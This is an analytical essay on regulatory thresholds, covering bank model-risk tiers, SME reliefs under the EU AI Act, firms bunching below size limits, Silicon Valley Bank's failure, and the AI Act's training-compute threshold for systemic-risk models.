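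### How a bank can lower a model's rank

A bank sets the thresholds for ranking its own models, and it gains from low ranks because they mean less validation, fewer delays and a smaller team. Suppose its policy puts any model that affects more than $1 billion of loans in the top rank. A model that scores a $2.4 billion portfolio would be in that rank, but if the bank builds three regional versions, each affects only $800 million and drops a rank. SR 26-2 partly addresses this by calling on banks to consider risk in aggregate, including from models that rely on the same assumptions, data or methods. An examiner can ask whether the three versions share code and training data. If one correction would fix all three, they carry the risk of a single $2.4 billion model.

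The European Commission treats split products similarly under the AI Act, but there the question is whether the system is high-risk at all. In a bank the rank is a matter of degree, which makes the bank's position easier to defend. The bank can truthfully say that the regional versions behave differently and that if one failed, the other two would still work.

Calling a model's output advisory directly lowers its exposure, because exposure depends on how much the output matters to a decision. Suppose loan officers decide 10,000 applications in a year and follow the model's recommendation in 9,800. The bank may say that its officers decide and the model only informs them, while an examiner may suspect that the officers simply accept its recommendations. The 98 per cent agreement rate alone does not show who is right, because officers who judged each application themselves would also agree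 that often with a very good model.

A better test is to hide the model's recommendation from officers. If they disagree with the model on 75 of 500 files (15 per cent) without seeing its recommendation, but on only 2 per cent when they can see it, the model is changing many decisions that the bank attributes to its staff, and the bank should count it as more than advice. SR 26-2 does not require such an experiment. The OCC's framework comes closer, because it distinguishes people who approve each output before use from people who monitor the system with a "practical ability to intervene", and it takes operating volume into account when setting how much involvement is enough.

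The argument for relying on a vendor's validation is the most understandable of these, especially at a small bank with no statisticians. SR 26-2 acknowledges that vendors may refuse to reveal their code, data or methods, but says its principles still apply. It also allows "internal or outside parties" to do the validation, so a bank might conclude that the vendor's own report is enough.

A vendor's report on its model may be accurate but still not help a particular bank. For example, the vendor may have tested the model on borrowers across the country and found a default rate of 3 per cent, as predicted, while a bank in a farming region sees 6 per cent after a drought. The bank can detect this difference without the vendor's code by comparing the model's predictions with its own results, and SR 26-2 treats such monitoring as sound practice. Singapore is firmer, holding firms accountable for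 the AI in the services they deliver even when a third party developed or runs it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

A bank's internal ranking of its models cannot capture the danger of many banks buying the same model. If fifty banks each use it for $200 million of loans, each may reasonably rank it low, yet an error would affect $10 billion of loans at once. Only a supervisor that sees all fifty model inventories can add up the loans affected. SR 26-2 describes an inventory as common industry practice, and a bank below the $30 billion threshold has little reason to keep one for its examiners.

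Banks may also be able to put off validation. Validation normally comes before a model's first use, but under SR 26-2 an urgent business need may justify using the model earlier, with limits or closer monitoring. The agencies set no deadline for the later validation, so a bank could keep a provisional model running for years. Examiners therefore have reason to ask how many provisional models a bank is running and how long each has been in use.

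### What supervisors found when they looked

US evidence on these tactics is scarce because examination findings are confidential. Outsiders cannot count how often examiners raised a model's rank or rejected a bank's claim that a model was advisory. A rare public account is the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure, which found that the bank had changed a model's assumptions in a way that made its interest-rate risk look smaller.

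In December 2024, after examining practices at selected banks, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) released recommendations on AI model risk management (summarised in Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence*). The banks rated their AI by its impact, its complexity and how far they relied on it. Most had independent staff validate higher-rated AI before use and had the developers' colleagues review the rest. MAS presented these as good practices for others to adopt. The review shows that large banks can scale their checks to an AI system's rating, but not how often they rated a system too low.

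Large euro-area banks use their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital they must hold, and they save money when the figure is low. The European Central Bank's review of these models, which ended in 2021, gives an idea of how far a bank's own judgement can drift. Supervisors carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks and recorded more than 5,800 findings. As a result, the risk-weighted assets that the models produced rose by about €275 billion, or 12 per cent.

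Some of the increase came from supervisors imposing a common interpretation where the rules had allowed several, so the increase does not measure deliberate gaming. But these were among the most closely supervised models in banking. Banks had validated them internally and supervisors had approved them before use, while a low-ranked AI model gets neither check in full. To measure whether banks rank such models honestly, a supervisor would have to re-rate a sample of the models that banks ranked lowest, without seeing the banks' reasons. Neither MAS nor the European Central Bank set out to do this.

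## Lighter duties for smaller firms

In US bank supervision, a size threshold can put a bank almost entirely outside the model guidance. Size matters less under the EU AI Act. A small provider of a high-risk system has the same duties as a large one, but it may meet some of them in a simpler form and gets cheaper, faster help. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, better known as the Digital Omnibus, extended several of these reliefs from SMEs to small mid-caps (SMCs).

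### Who counts as small

The Act takes its definitions of SMEs and SMCs from Commission recommendations. An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet total of at most €43 million. An SMC has fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet total of at most €129 million. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other civil society groups, warns that the SMC limits may rise to 1,000 staff and €200 million in turnover.

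A firm has to meet only one of the two financial limits to count as an SME, which helps start-ups, because they often hold a lot of money and sell little. The German AI Association (2026), an industry body, argues that a single funding round can push a company out of the SME class. But a start-up with 40 staff and €4 million in sales that raised €100 million would remain an SME, because its turnover would still be low even though its balance sheet had passed €43 million. It would lose that status by hiring another 210 people or by selling a large stake to certain kinds of investor. The association also says that the reliefs disappear "overnight", but ordinary growth changes a firm's class only after two accounting years above the limit.

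A firm's choice of investor can affect its size category because the recommendations add up staff and turnover across connected companies. If another company owns between 25 and 50 per cent of a firm, the two are partner enterprises, and the firm must count a matching share of the other's staff and turnover. If it owns more than half, they are linked enterprises, and the firm must count all of the other's staff and turnover. The table applies these rules to the 40-person start-up and a corporate shareholder with 2,000 staff and €400 million in turnover.

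| Shareholder's stake | Staff counted | Turnover counted | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 40 | €4 million | SME |
| 30 per cent | 640 | €124 million | SMC |
| 60 per cent | 2,040 | €404 million | Neither |

Venture capital funds and universities can usually hold up to half of a firm without changing its size class. The rule makes sense because a start-up with a passive investor, unlike a subsidiary, has no parent company whose lawyers it can use.

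A subsidiary that wants the reliefs could argue that only its own staff matter, because the Act's definition of an SME cites only the article of the recommendation that contains the limits, not the later one on how to count. This argument is weak, because nobody can apply a limit without a counting rule, and the obvious one is in the same document.

### What the reliefs change

An SME or SMC may supply its technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. The form must still cover every element the Act lists for larger firms. The German AI Association supports this relief but warns that a form with too little information would leave notified bodies unable to assess anything and would hurt the firms that need a credible certificate.

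The Act lists thirteen aspects of a quality management system, including test procedures, data management and incident reporting. Article 17(2), which scales their implementation to the provider's size, has mentioned SMEs and SMCs in particular since July. A firm of 40 may therefore write a two-page test procedure, but it must still have one. The German AI Association reads the provision as a right to a "reduced set" of processes, which the text does not grant.

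Article 63 goes further, with a separate simplified route. Until July it was open only to microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff. It is now open to all SMEs except those with a partner or linked enterprise, however small that enterprise is. A start-up that is 30 per cent owned by a company of five people, for example, is still an SME but cannot use the route. Eligible firms may meet "certain elements" of the quality management duty in a simplified manner, and European Commission guidelines will determine which ones. The Commission had planned guidelines that covered SMCs too, but the final law leaves SMCs out.

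Firms can also get help in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a provider develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Each member state must have at least one running by 2 August 2027. SMEs get priority and normally pay nothing. A provider that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot receive an administrative fine for breaching the Act in the sandbox. It also receives a report at the end, which other authorities must take "positively into account".

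The timetable makes this less useful. If a sandbox opens on the last permitted day and the authority takes the full three months to answer an application, a start-up enters at the beginning of November 2027, a month before the duties for listed uses begin. The AI Office may set up an EU-level sandbox with priority for both SMEs and SMCs, but only for systems it supervises, and few small companies make those.

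The amended Act also requires those who set fees for outside conformity assessments to reduce them for SMEs according to size. This helps makers of regulated products most, because providers of most listed uses assess their own systems and pay no such fee.

None of these reliefs affects classification. Article 6 does not mention firm size, so a system with a listed use is high-risk however small the firm that built it. Article 63 lists the duties that firms on the simplified route must still meet in full, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, human oversight and monitoring after sale.

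### One exam-grading system, two firms

Suppose the 40-person start-up and a firm with 700 staff and €120 million in turnover sell the same software for grading school exams. Neither has a partner or linked enterprise. Evaluating learning outcomes is a listed use, so both products are high-risk.

| | 40-person start-up (SME) | 700-person firm (SMC) |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified documentation form | Yes | Yes |
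| Quality management scaled to size | Yes | Yes, but for a much larger organisation |
| Simplified route under Article 63 | Yes | No |
| National sandbox | Priority, normally free | May apply, without a right to free access |
| Lower fees for outside assessment | Yes in principle, but the software needs no such assessment | No |
| Limits on error, risk management, human oversight | Full duties | Full duties |

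The reliefs matter far more to the start-up. Assume that full paperwork would cost either firm €150,000 in the first year, and that the reliefs cut this to €100,000 for the start-up and €130,000 for the larger firm. The start-up's cost falls from 3.75 to 2.5 per cent of its turnover. The larger firm's cost falls from about 0.13 to 0.11 per cent, a change that is unlikely to decide whether it sells the product.

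The size of the firms does not indicate how many pupils they affect. If an education ministry uses the start-up's software to mark 400,000 exam papers a year, and language schools use the larger firm's to mark 50,000, a 1 per cent error rate for both would produce 4,000 wrong grades from the start-up's software and 500 from the larger firm's.

### What compliance is estimated to cost

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. But the study behind it estimated that a firm needing to build a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 at the start and about €71,000 a year afterwards.

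The two sets of figures are compatible, because the first cost arises for each system and the second for each firm. Firm size matters because of the second cost. A firm that spends €260,000 on a quality system and sells ten high-risk products pays €26,000 per product, while a start-up with one product pays the whole amount. Intellera (2022) built on the same study to estimate costs for SMEs, in four scenarios according to a summary on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Intellera favoured regulation but warned that high compliance costs could easily cripple smaller firms.

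Later estimates from industry and its supporters are higher. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that complying through harmonised standards will cost SMEs at least about €200,000 a year. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a 2025 figure from the German AI Association of €300,000 a year, made up of more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff.

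Certification makes up two thirds of that last figure, and many providers may not need it. The exam-grading start-up assesses its own system, so the Act does not require it to buy a certificate, though a cautious customer might. Without certification the estimate falls to about €100,000 a year, roughly the cost of one qualified employee. That is still a lot for a firm with €4 million in sales.

The €31 billion in the magazine's title is a total that the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, published in 2021. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's study, objected that the total treated their worst case, a firm that does none of the required work already, as typical. Such totals also don't show how unevenly the cost falls. Ireland's Department of Enterprise expects the Act to place few or no obligations on most businesses that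 use AI.

For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) held 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups in September and October 2025. Their empirical chapter gives no costs in euros, but it helps to explain why cost estimates differ so much. The online bank N26 put the overlap between the Act's conformity assessment and existing German banking rules at about 90 per cent. The head of compliance at Tiplu, a medical software company, saw human oversight as the only really new element. Firms like these have already spent much of the money needed to comply. By contrast, the chief executive of Zana Technologies, a digital health company, described a start-up that must hire a regulatory officer on its first day, along with its chief technology officer.

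Prior regulation may matter as much as size, so a small medical software firm may be better prepared than a large retailer. The interviews are weaker evidence on whether small firms can cope. The head of research at Empion, which sells hiring software, called the requirements "by no means unfeasible" for Empion but "virtually impossible" for smaller companies. The same interviewee described the Act as about a thousand pages long, although it fills 144 pages of the EU's Official Journal. The German AI Association supported the study and then cited its interviews, including the thousand-page claim, in its statement on the Omnibus, so the study and the statement are not independent evidence of the burden.

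### The GDPR exemption that few firms could use

The EU had eased duties for smaller organisations before. Since 2018 the GDPR, its data protection law, has required organisations to record which personal data they process and why. Article 30(5) exempts those with fewer than 250 staff, unless the processing is likely to put people's rights at risk, is more than occasional, or includes sensitive data such as health information.

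Any one of the three conditions is enough to remove the exemption. A bakery with twelve staff pays them every month, which is not occasional, and notes who is off sick, which is health data, so it must keep a record of both. The EU's data protection authorities confirmed this reading in 2018, but said a small firm need not record processing that is occasional and harmless. Because almost every employer runs a payroll, the exemption saved small firms very little work.

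In May 2025 the Commission proposed raising the limit to 750 staff and keeping only the exception for processing likely to result in a high risk. The Council of the EU (2025) took up the proposal as part of a wider plan to open SME reliefs in existing laws to SMCs. Data protection authorities broadly supported the aim but asked the Commission to explain why it had chosen 750. Under the proposal the bakery would no longer need a record, but the exam-grading start-up probably would, because systematically evaluating children is the kind of processing that data protection authorities treat as high-risk.

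Most of the effect would come from the change to the exceptions. Raising the limit from 250 to 750 staff would have achieved almost nothing on its own, because even firms with 100 staff could not use the exemption. But the new exception has a drawback. A firm has to know what data it processes to judge whether the risk is high, and it would learn that from the record. A firm that has never kept a record has to judge from memory, and an inspector has less evidence to check that judgement against.

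The GDPR proposal lightens duties for smaller firms only where the risk is not high. The AI Act could hardly copy this approach, because most of its duties fall on providers of systems it already classes as high-risk. It can only make those duties easier to document, and the benefit to small firms will depend on forms and guidelines that the Commission writes.

### Harm against fixed costs

EDRi accepts that small providers may need practical help, but calls company size a "particularly problematic" proxy for AI risk. It mainly objects to extending the reliefs to SMCs, which can have hundreds of staff and still build tools for surveillance or exclusion. The exam example supports its general point about size and risk. But EDRi overstates its case when it calls the reliefs exemptions, since the Act keeps the required level of protection the same. The risk is that failures to meet that level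 would be harder to detect. If the simplified form requires less detail about testing, a market surveillance authority could miss a fault that the full version would have revealed.

Industry groups reply that the same duties weigh more heavily on smaller firms. *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, argues that large model providers with compliance teams can absorb the burden and SMEs cannot. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness argued more broadly that new regulatory burdens are especially costly for SMEs and self-defeating in digital sectors. If small firms leave the market, buyers have fewer products to choose from and become more dependent on the largest suppliers.

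The best evidence for this comes from the GDPR. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, the websites' use of such suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some may have left because their developers could not justify the data they collected, which is what the law was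 meant to achieve.

These studies show that a law can favour large firms, but not that simpler paperwork would prevent it. Websites dropped small suppliers because they trusted larger ones more, and Hacker and colleagues found the same tendency among buyers of AI. An interviewee at Jungheinrich, which makes warehouse equipment, thought that Adobe and Microsoft took their obligations seriously but saw "major deficits" among smaller vendors. A school authority choosing between the two exam-grading products may well think the same way. Notified bodies have to accept the simplified form, but customers don't have to, and some may take it as a sign that the start-up has less evidence.

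The argument from fixed costs is much stronger for SMEs than for SMCs. The European Union justified extending SME relief to SMCs by saying that they face similar administrative burdens and should not meet the rules for large companies as soon as they outgrow the SME class. That reasoning supports a gradual transition more strongly than lasting relief for a firm with €120 million in turnover. The legislators seem to have partly agreed, since they reserved free sandboxes, lower assessment fees and the Article 63 route for SMEs.

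More time would also have helped small firms without changing their duties. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance wanted enforcement against SMEs to start at least six months after the standards, sandboxes and guidance were ready. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a civil society group, was sceptical of a general delay but could imagine lenient enforcement for SMEs in the first two years. The legislators instead postponed the high-risk duties for everyone, including large firms.

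Small providers also depend on larger ones for information, which size-based relief cannot supply. The German AI Association complains that large customers use contracts to push compliance work onto small providers, and suppliers can do the same. If the start-up builds its exam grader on a large company's model, Article 25(4) requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access the start-up needs to comply. If it adapts a general-purpose chatbot instead, the chatbot's maker must normally hand over documentation and explain known faults, but not if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Such a clause could create more work for the start-up than the simplified form saves.

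## How firms behave near numerical thresholds

The 250-employee limit for SMEs and the $30 billion threshold in US guidance on bank models both replace a judgement with a number, so nobody has to argue about whether a firm with 240 staff is small. But firms also know exactly where heavier duties begin, and one that would end up slightly above the threshold can often arrange to stay below it.

### Measuring avoidance

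Economists detect firms staying below a threshold by looking at the distribution of firm sizes. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases. If costly duties begin at a certain size, some firms that would have been just above the limit stay just below it, which leaves a bulge below the limit and a gap above it. Suppose the duties begin at 50 employees, and the smooth curve implies that 100 firms should have 48 or 49 employees and 95 should have 50 or 51. If the real numbers are 140 and 55, about 40 firms have probably stayed below the limit to avoid the duties.

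The best-known case is France, where many labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, uses the distortion in firm sizes at that limit to estimate what the laws cost. Using data from 1995 to 2007, it estimates that the cost to firms is equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour, and that the economy loses 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. The loss is larger when wages are assumed not to fall freely, because firms that cannot pay less hire fewer people instead.

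A bulge in the number of firms just below a 50-employee limit does not show how they stayed under it. A firm with 49 employees may have turned down orders, hired agency workers, opened a second company or miscounted its staff.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, applied the same idea to US banks. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, imposed extra rules on banks with more than $10 billion in assets, including annual stress tests and a cap on debit card fees. Banks above $50 billion faced further rules on capital and liquidity, and had to plan for their own failure. After the law passed, unusually many banks had assets just below each limit. These clusters did not exist before the law, and there were none at $20 billion and $40 billion, which are equally round numbers but triggered no rules. The clusters shrank after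 Congress relaxed the law in 2018. This pattern is hard to explain unless banks were limiting their reported size to avoid the rules.

The study uses the bulge to estimate what the rules cost the bank that is indifferent between shrinking to the limit and accepting them. If Δ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of that bank's preferred size to the limit, the rules cost it a share of its profits equal to 1 − (1 + Δ)e^(−Δ). At $10 billion the estimated cost is 0.41 per cent of annual profits. This implies a Δ of about 0.093, so the indifferent bank would otherwise have grown to almost $11 billion. At $50 billion the additional cost is 0.11 per cent, and the indifferent bank would have grown to about $52.4 billion.

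A bank may be willing to give up 9 per cent of its assets to avoid losing 0.41 per cent of its profits. Its last loans earn it very little because it must offer higher interest to attract the money for them. A threshold can therefore distort firms' sizes noticeably even when the rules behind it cost little to follow.

For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the two costs together come to $4.16 million a year, about the pay of 52 compliance officers. Estimates based on banks' own survey answers are usually much higher, and Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks inflate them to win relief, which is a reason for caution about the compliance costs that AI firms and their associations report. The $4.16 million estimate also has limits, because it includes every cost to banks that begins at the threshold, even income lost to the cap on card fees, and leaves out what the public loses when banks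 avoid the rules.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that banks near a limit also restructure or merge to spread fixed costs over more assets. Because a merger takes a bank over the limit, the bulge of banks just below it would reflect only part of the effect on banks' behaviour.

How a rule measures size also matters. Suppose a bank ends the four quarters of a year with $10.4 billion, $10.3 billion, $10.2 billion and $9.9 billion in assets. The stress-test rule uses the average, $10.2 billion, so the bank must run the test. But the bank escapes the cap on card fees, which depends on assets at the end of the year, and supervision by the federal consumer protection agency, which depends on the lowest of the four quarters. An average is harder to manipulate than the figure on a single date, because a bank would have to stay small for most of the year.

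### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank grew past a size threshold faster than the stricter rules could take effect. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for automatic enhanced supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how to treat banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve kept the strictest standards for the eight most systemically important US banks and tailored the requirements for other large ones. Silicon Valley Bank had $71 billion in assets that year, above the old $50 billion threshold, and more than $211 billion in 2021.

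The bank faced higher standards from 2021, but with a long transition period. Averaging makes a threshold harder to manipulate, but it also adds delay when a bank is growing quickly. For example, a bank that ends four successive quarters with $70 billion, $85 billion, $95 billion and $115 billion has an average of about $91 billion, so it would not yet have crossed a $100 billion threshold.

In its April 2023 review, the Federal Reserve first blamed the bank's managers for failing to manage its interest-rate risk and its reliance on uninsured deposits. It then criticised its own staff, who until 2021 had rated the bank's liquidity as strong on the basis of limited reviews designed for smaller firms. The team that took over that year inherited the view that the bank was well managed, which made downgrades harder. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners found weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate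 risk, but supervisors issued no formal finding until November 2022, four months before the bank failed.

The review's last finding was that the 2019 tailoring changes had lowered the standards for the bank, made the rules more complex and encouraged less assertive supervision. Supervisors had to meet a higher burden of proof and did not want to appear to impose large-bank standards early.

American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* disputes this last finding. It also criticises the bank's managers and supervisors, but it blames inflation and the Federal Reserve's tightening of financial conditions rather than the 2018 reform. Some facts in the review support this view. The bank failed its own liquidity stress tests, so the existing requirements had already revealed the problem. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion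 the next day. The total was about two thirds of the bank's 2021 assets, far more than an ordinary liquidity rule would make a bank keep ready. According to the review, stricter requirements "may not have prevented" the failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

The reply is less convincing about the supervisors' slowness. They had the evidence and the power to act, but the review attributes part of their hesitation to the same policy of reducing burden. Tailoring probably made the bank weaker and its supervisors slower, but it is much less clear that the bank would have survived without tailoring.

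US supervisors have since moved towards more tailoring, at least for models, with the $30 billion threshold as one example. The recent limits on how examiners criticise banks also resemble the change in style that the review faulted.

### A computing threshold for AI models

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a quick formula for estimating this number for many large language models, which multiplies the number of parameters (the values a model learns) by the number of training tokens (word fragments) and then by six. By this formula, a model with 400 billion parameters uses 9.6 × 10^24 operations if trained on 4 trillion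 tokens, just below the threshold, and 1.08 × 10^25 if trained on 4.5 trillion, just above it.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, defends training compute as the best measure available before a model's release. A developer can estimate it in advance, outsiders can potentially verify it, and it rises with cost, so it singles out the developers with the most resources. The study recommends using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability.

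Nobody can yet test whether AI models cluster just below 10^25 operations, as economists did for banks near their threshold. The bank study had about 40,000 quarterly observations from public filings, but only a few dozen companies train models near this size, and most keep their computing totals secret. Erben and colleagues found that, among the developers of recent reasoning models, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods.

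A developer competing for the best model will not stay under 10^25 operations, because it would fall behind. A developer planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations has more reason to stay under. Extra compute brings diminishing returns, so the developer could cut a tenth of the run and lose little capability, much as a bank gives up its least profitable loans to stay under a size threshold.

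A provider whose training run slightly exceeds the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations may be able to report a figure below it without cutting any compute. The European Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent, so a provider can report 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25. If the provider calculates from the number of chips, the result also depends on how busy it assumes they were. A run that comes to 1.1 × 10^25 operations at 50 per cent use comes to 8.8 × 10^24 at 40 per cent. The provider has to document its assumptions, so an inspector can see which percentage it chose.

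### What enters the count

The Act counts the "cumulative" compute used for training, and the Commission's guidelines explain what that includes. The table applies the guidelines to a hypothetical model made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger "parent".

| Use of compute | Operations (× 10^24) | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6.0 | Yes |
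| Later fine-tuning by the same provider | 1.5 | Yes |
| Generating private training data with the parent | 1.5 | Yes, including data later discarded |
| Training the parent | 40.0 | No |
| Failed research experiments | 2.0 | No |
| Safety tests | 0.2 | No |
| Answering users' questions for a year | 20.0 | No |

The counted total is 9 × 10^24, which is under the threshold, although the provider used nearly eight times as much compute across everything in the table. The largest omission is the parent model. Leaving it out is reasonable in one respect, because a released parent is itself subject to the rules. A provider that keeps the parent for internal use, however, might argue that it never placed the model on the market. The guidelines partly address this by treating a model as placed on the market if the provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product. They do not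 specify whether distillation is such a process, but there seems to be a strong argument that it is when the product could not exist without the parent.

Synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has produced, gives providers smaller opportunities to lower their compute count. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. But if a data-generation experiment fails and the provider discards the results, none of that compute counts. A provider near the threshold therefore has a reason to describe a poor batch as a failed experiment. Publishing the data also means the compute used to generate it no longer counts, because nobody can easily distinguish public synthetic data from other public data. In the example, this would lower the count from 9 × 10^24 to 7.5 × 10^24, but competitors could then use the data too.

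The count also omits the compute a model uses to answer questions. This mattered less when nearly all gains in ability came from training. Newer models can work through a problem at length before answering, so two models with the same training total may differ greatly in what they can do. Erben and colleagues cite this change as one reason training compute has become a weaker guide to capability, along with synthetic data and training methods in which a model learns from its own attempts. The think tank CERRE (2025) also criticises the Act for relying on a one-dimensional threshold and recommends revising the framework in a technologically neutral way.

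The figures are also hard to check. Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers, monitoring large computing clusters, and comparing a chip-based estimate with one based on the model's design. This comparison can expose a false figure for a declared training run, but finding an undeclared run requires information from someone other than the provider.

### Contesting the presumption

The 10^25 threshold differs from a bank threshold because either the provider or the regulator can argue that it misclassifies a model. The current wording, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Developers plan their compute before a large training run, so the duty can arise before the run starts. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally"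 does not present systemic risks.

A provider's most promising argument against the presumption of systemic risk is that its model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. The provider must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. It does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk class, just as human review does not by itself take a hiring tool out of the high-risk class.

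This argument gets easier to make over time because models are compared with the most advanced ones. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might have been among the best when the Act passed, but a new one trained with the same number may now be far behind. The Commission can raise the threshold by a formal legal act, so that these providers would not each have to make the argument.

A provider cannot use the procedure to delay its extra duties, because they continue while the Commission decides. According to the European Commission's published answers to questions, a provider that wins is free of these duties only once it learns of the decision. A provider that loses has owed them since its model met the threshold.

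No successful challenge is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none has succeeded. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not the arguments it has accepted, so an outsider might notice only that a large model was missing from the list.

Staying under the line does not guarantee a lighter regime, because the Commission can designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced ones. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. With a count of 9 × 10^24, the Commission has to show that the model is dangerous enough for the class, whereas above the line the provider has to show that it is not.

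### Modified models and related companies

A company that modifies another company's model may itself become a provider. The Commission considers this to happen when the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and its indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the company that modified it takes on the corresponding duties.

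Because the line is a third of the original model's training compute, a company modifying a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations may use almost 2 × 10^25 without crossing it. That is nearly twice the amount that triggers the presumption for a new model. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's total, the line falls to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, so companies that modify very large models have a reason to find out the total. The Commission defends a relative line by arguing that the same change takes more compute on a larger model. It also concedes that few modifications currently reach the line.

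Compute is a poor guide to the risk of the most worrying modifications. Removing a model's safety training can take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, yet may change the risk more than a long period of ordinary training. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a company that removes safety training as a provider, but the company would have little warning.

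Whether the presumption applies can also depend on who does the training. Suppose a provider trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and then fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the presumption applies. If an independent company does the fine-tuning instead, it has used only 22 per cent of the original compute, so it is not a provider, and the original model stays under the threshold. The guidelines prevent the simplest version of this manoeuvre by counting work done "on behalf of the provider". They also suggest looking at who controls the model's weights (its learned parameters). Fine-tuning by a sister company under the group's instructions would therefore probably still count towards the total.

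California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, but it requires a developer to publish and follow a safety framework only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that has raised $5 billion but sells little can therefore train such a model without this duty. If its revenue then jumps from $100 million to $2 billion during 2027, the duty begins in 2028, a milder version of the delay at Silicon Valley Bank.

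Adding affiliates' revenue stops a large group from getting under a revenue threshold by placing its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales. But only companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or have the same owner count as affiliates. A technology company with a 30 per cent stake and no control does not count, even if it supplies most of the developer's chips. The EU's definition of an SME, by contrast, would count 30 per cent of that investor's staff and turnover.

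### Counting users

The EU's Digital Services Act places obligations on online platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These platforms must assess their systemic risks, pay for independent audits, publish a searchable record of their advertisements and pay a supervisory fee. Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando have both challenged their inclusion in court, on different grounds.

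Amazon accepted that its store had more than 45 million users but challenged the threshold itself. In the EU General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), it argued that illegal goods are more common on small marketplaces and that the law could have been less restrictive. The judges agreed that the duties interfered with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business, but they applied the same lenient standard as in the 1990 hormones case, under which a measure is unlawful only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". They held that the existence of a less restrictive alternative was not enough to show this, so the necessity test offers very little protection to a company that challenges the legislature's own choice.

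The EU General Court considered Amazon's proposals to judge platforms by qualitative criteria or to use the user threshold only as a presumption. It replied that assessing each platform separately would take longer and cost more, which Amazon had not disputed. It also reasoned that a large marketplace exposes more people than a small one if its checks fail, even if those checks have worked well so far. Amazon pointed out that a platform could reach most people in one country and still escape the rules, but the court thought such a platform less likely to create risks for the whole EU. Amazon's claims about cost failed partly because it did not estimate what the changes to its computer systems would cost.

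The AI Act already contains most of what Amazon wanted, since the 10^25 threshold creates a presumption that a provider can contest. A challenge to the number itself would therefore probably fail. A provider would have a better chance challenging the Commission's rejection of its evidence about a particular model.

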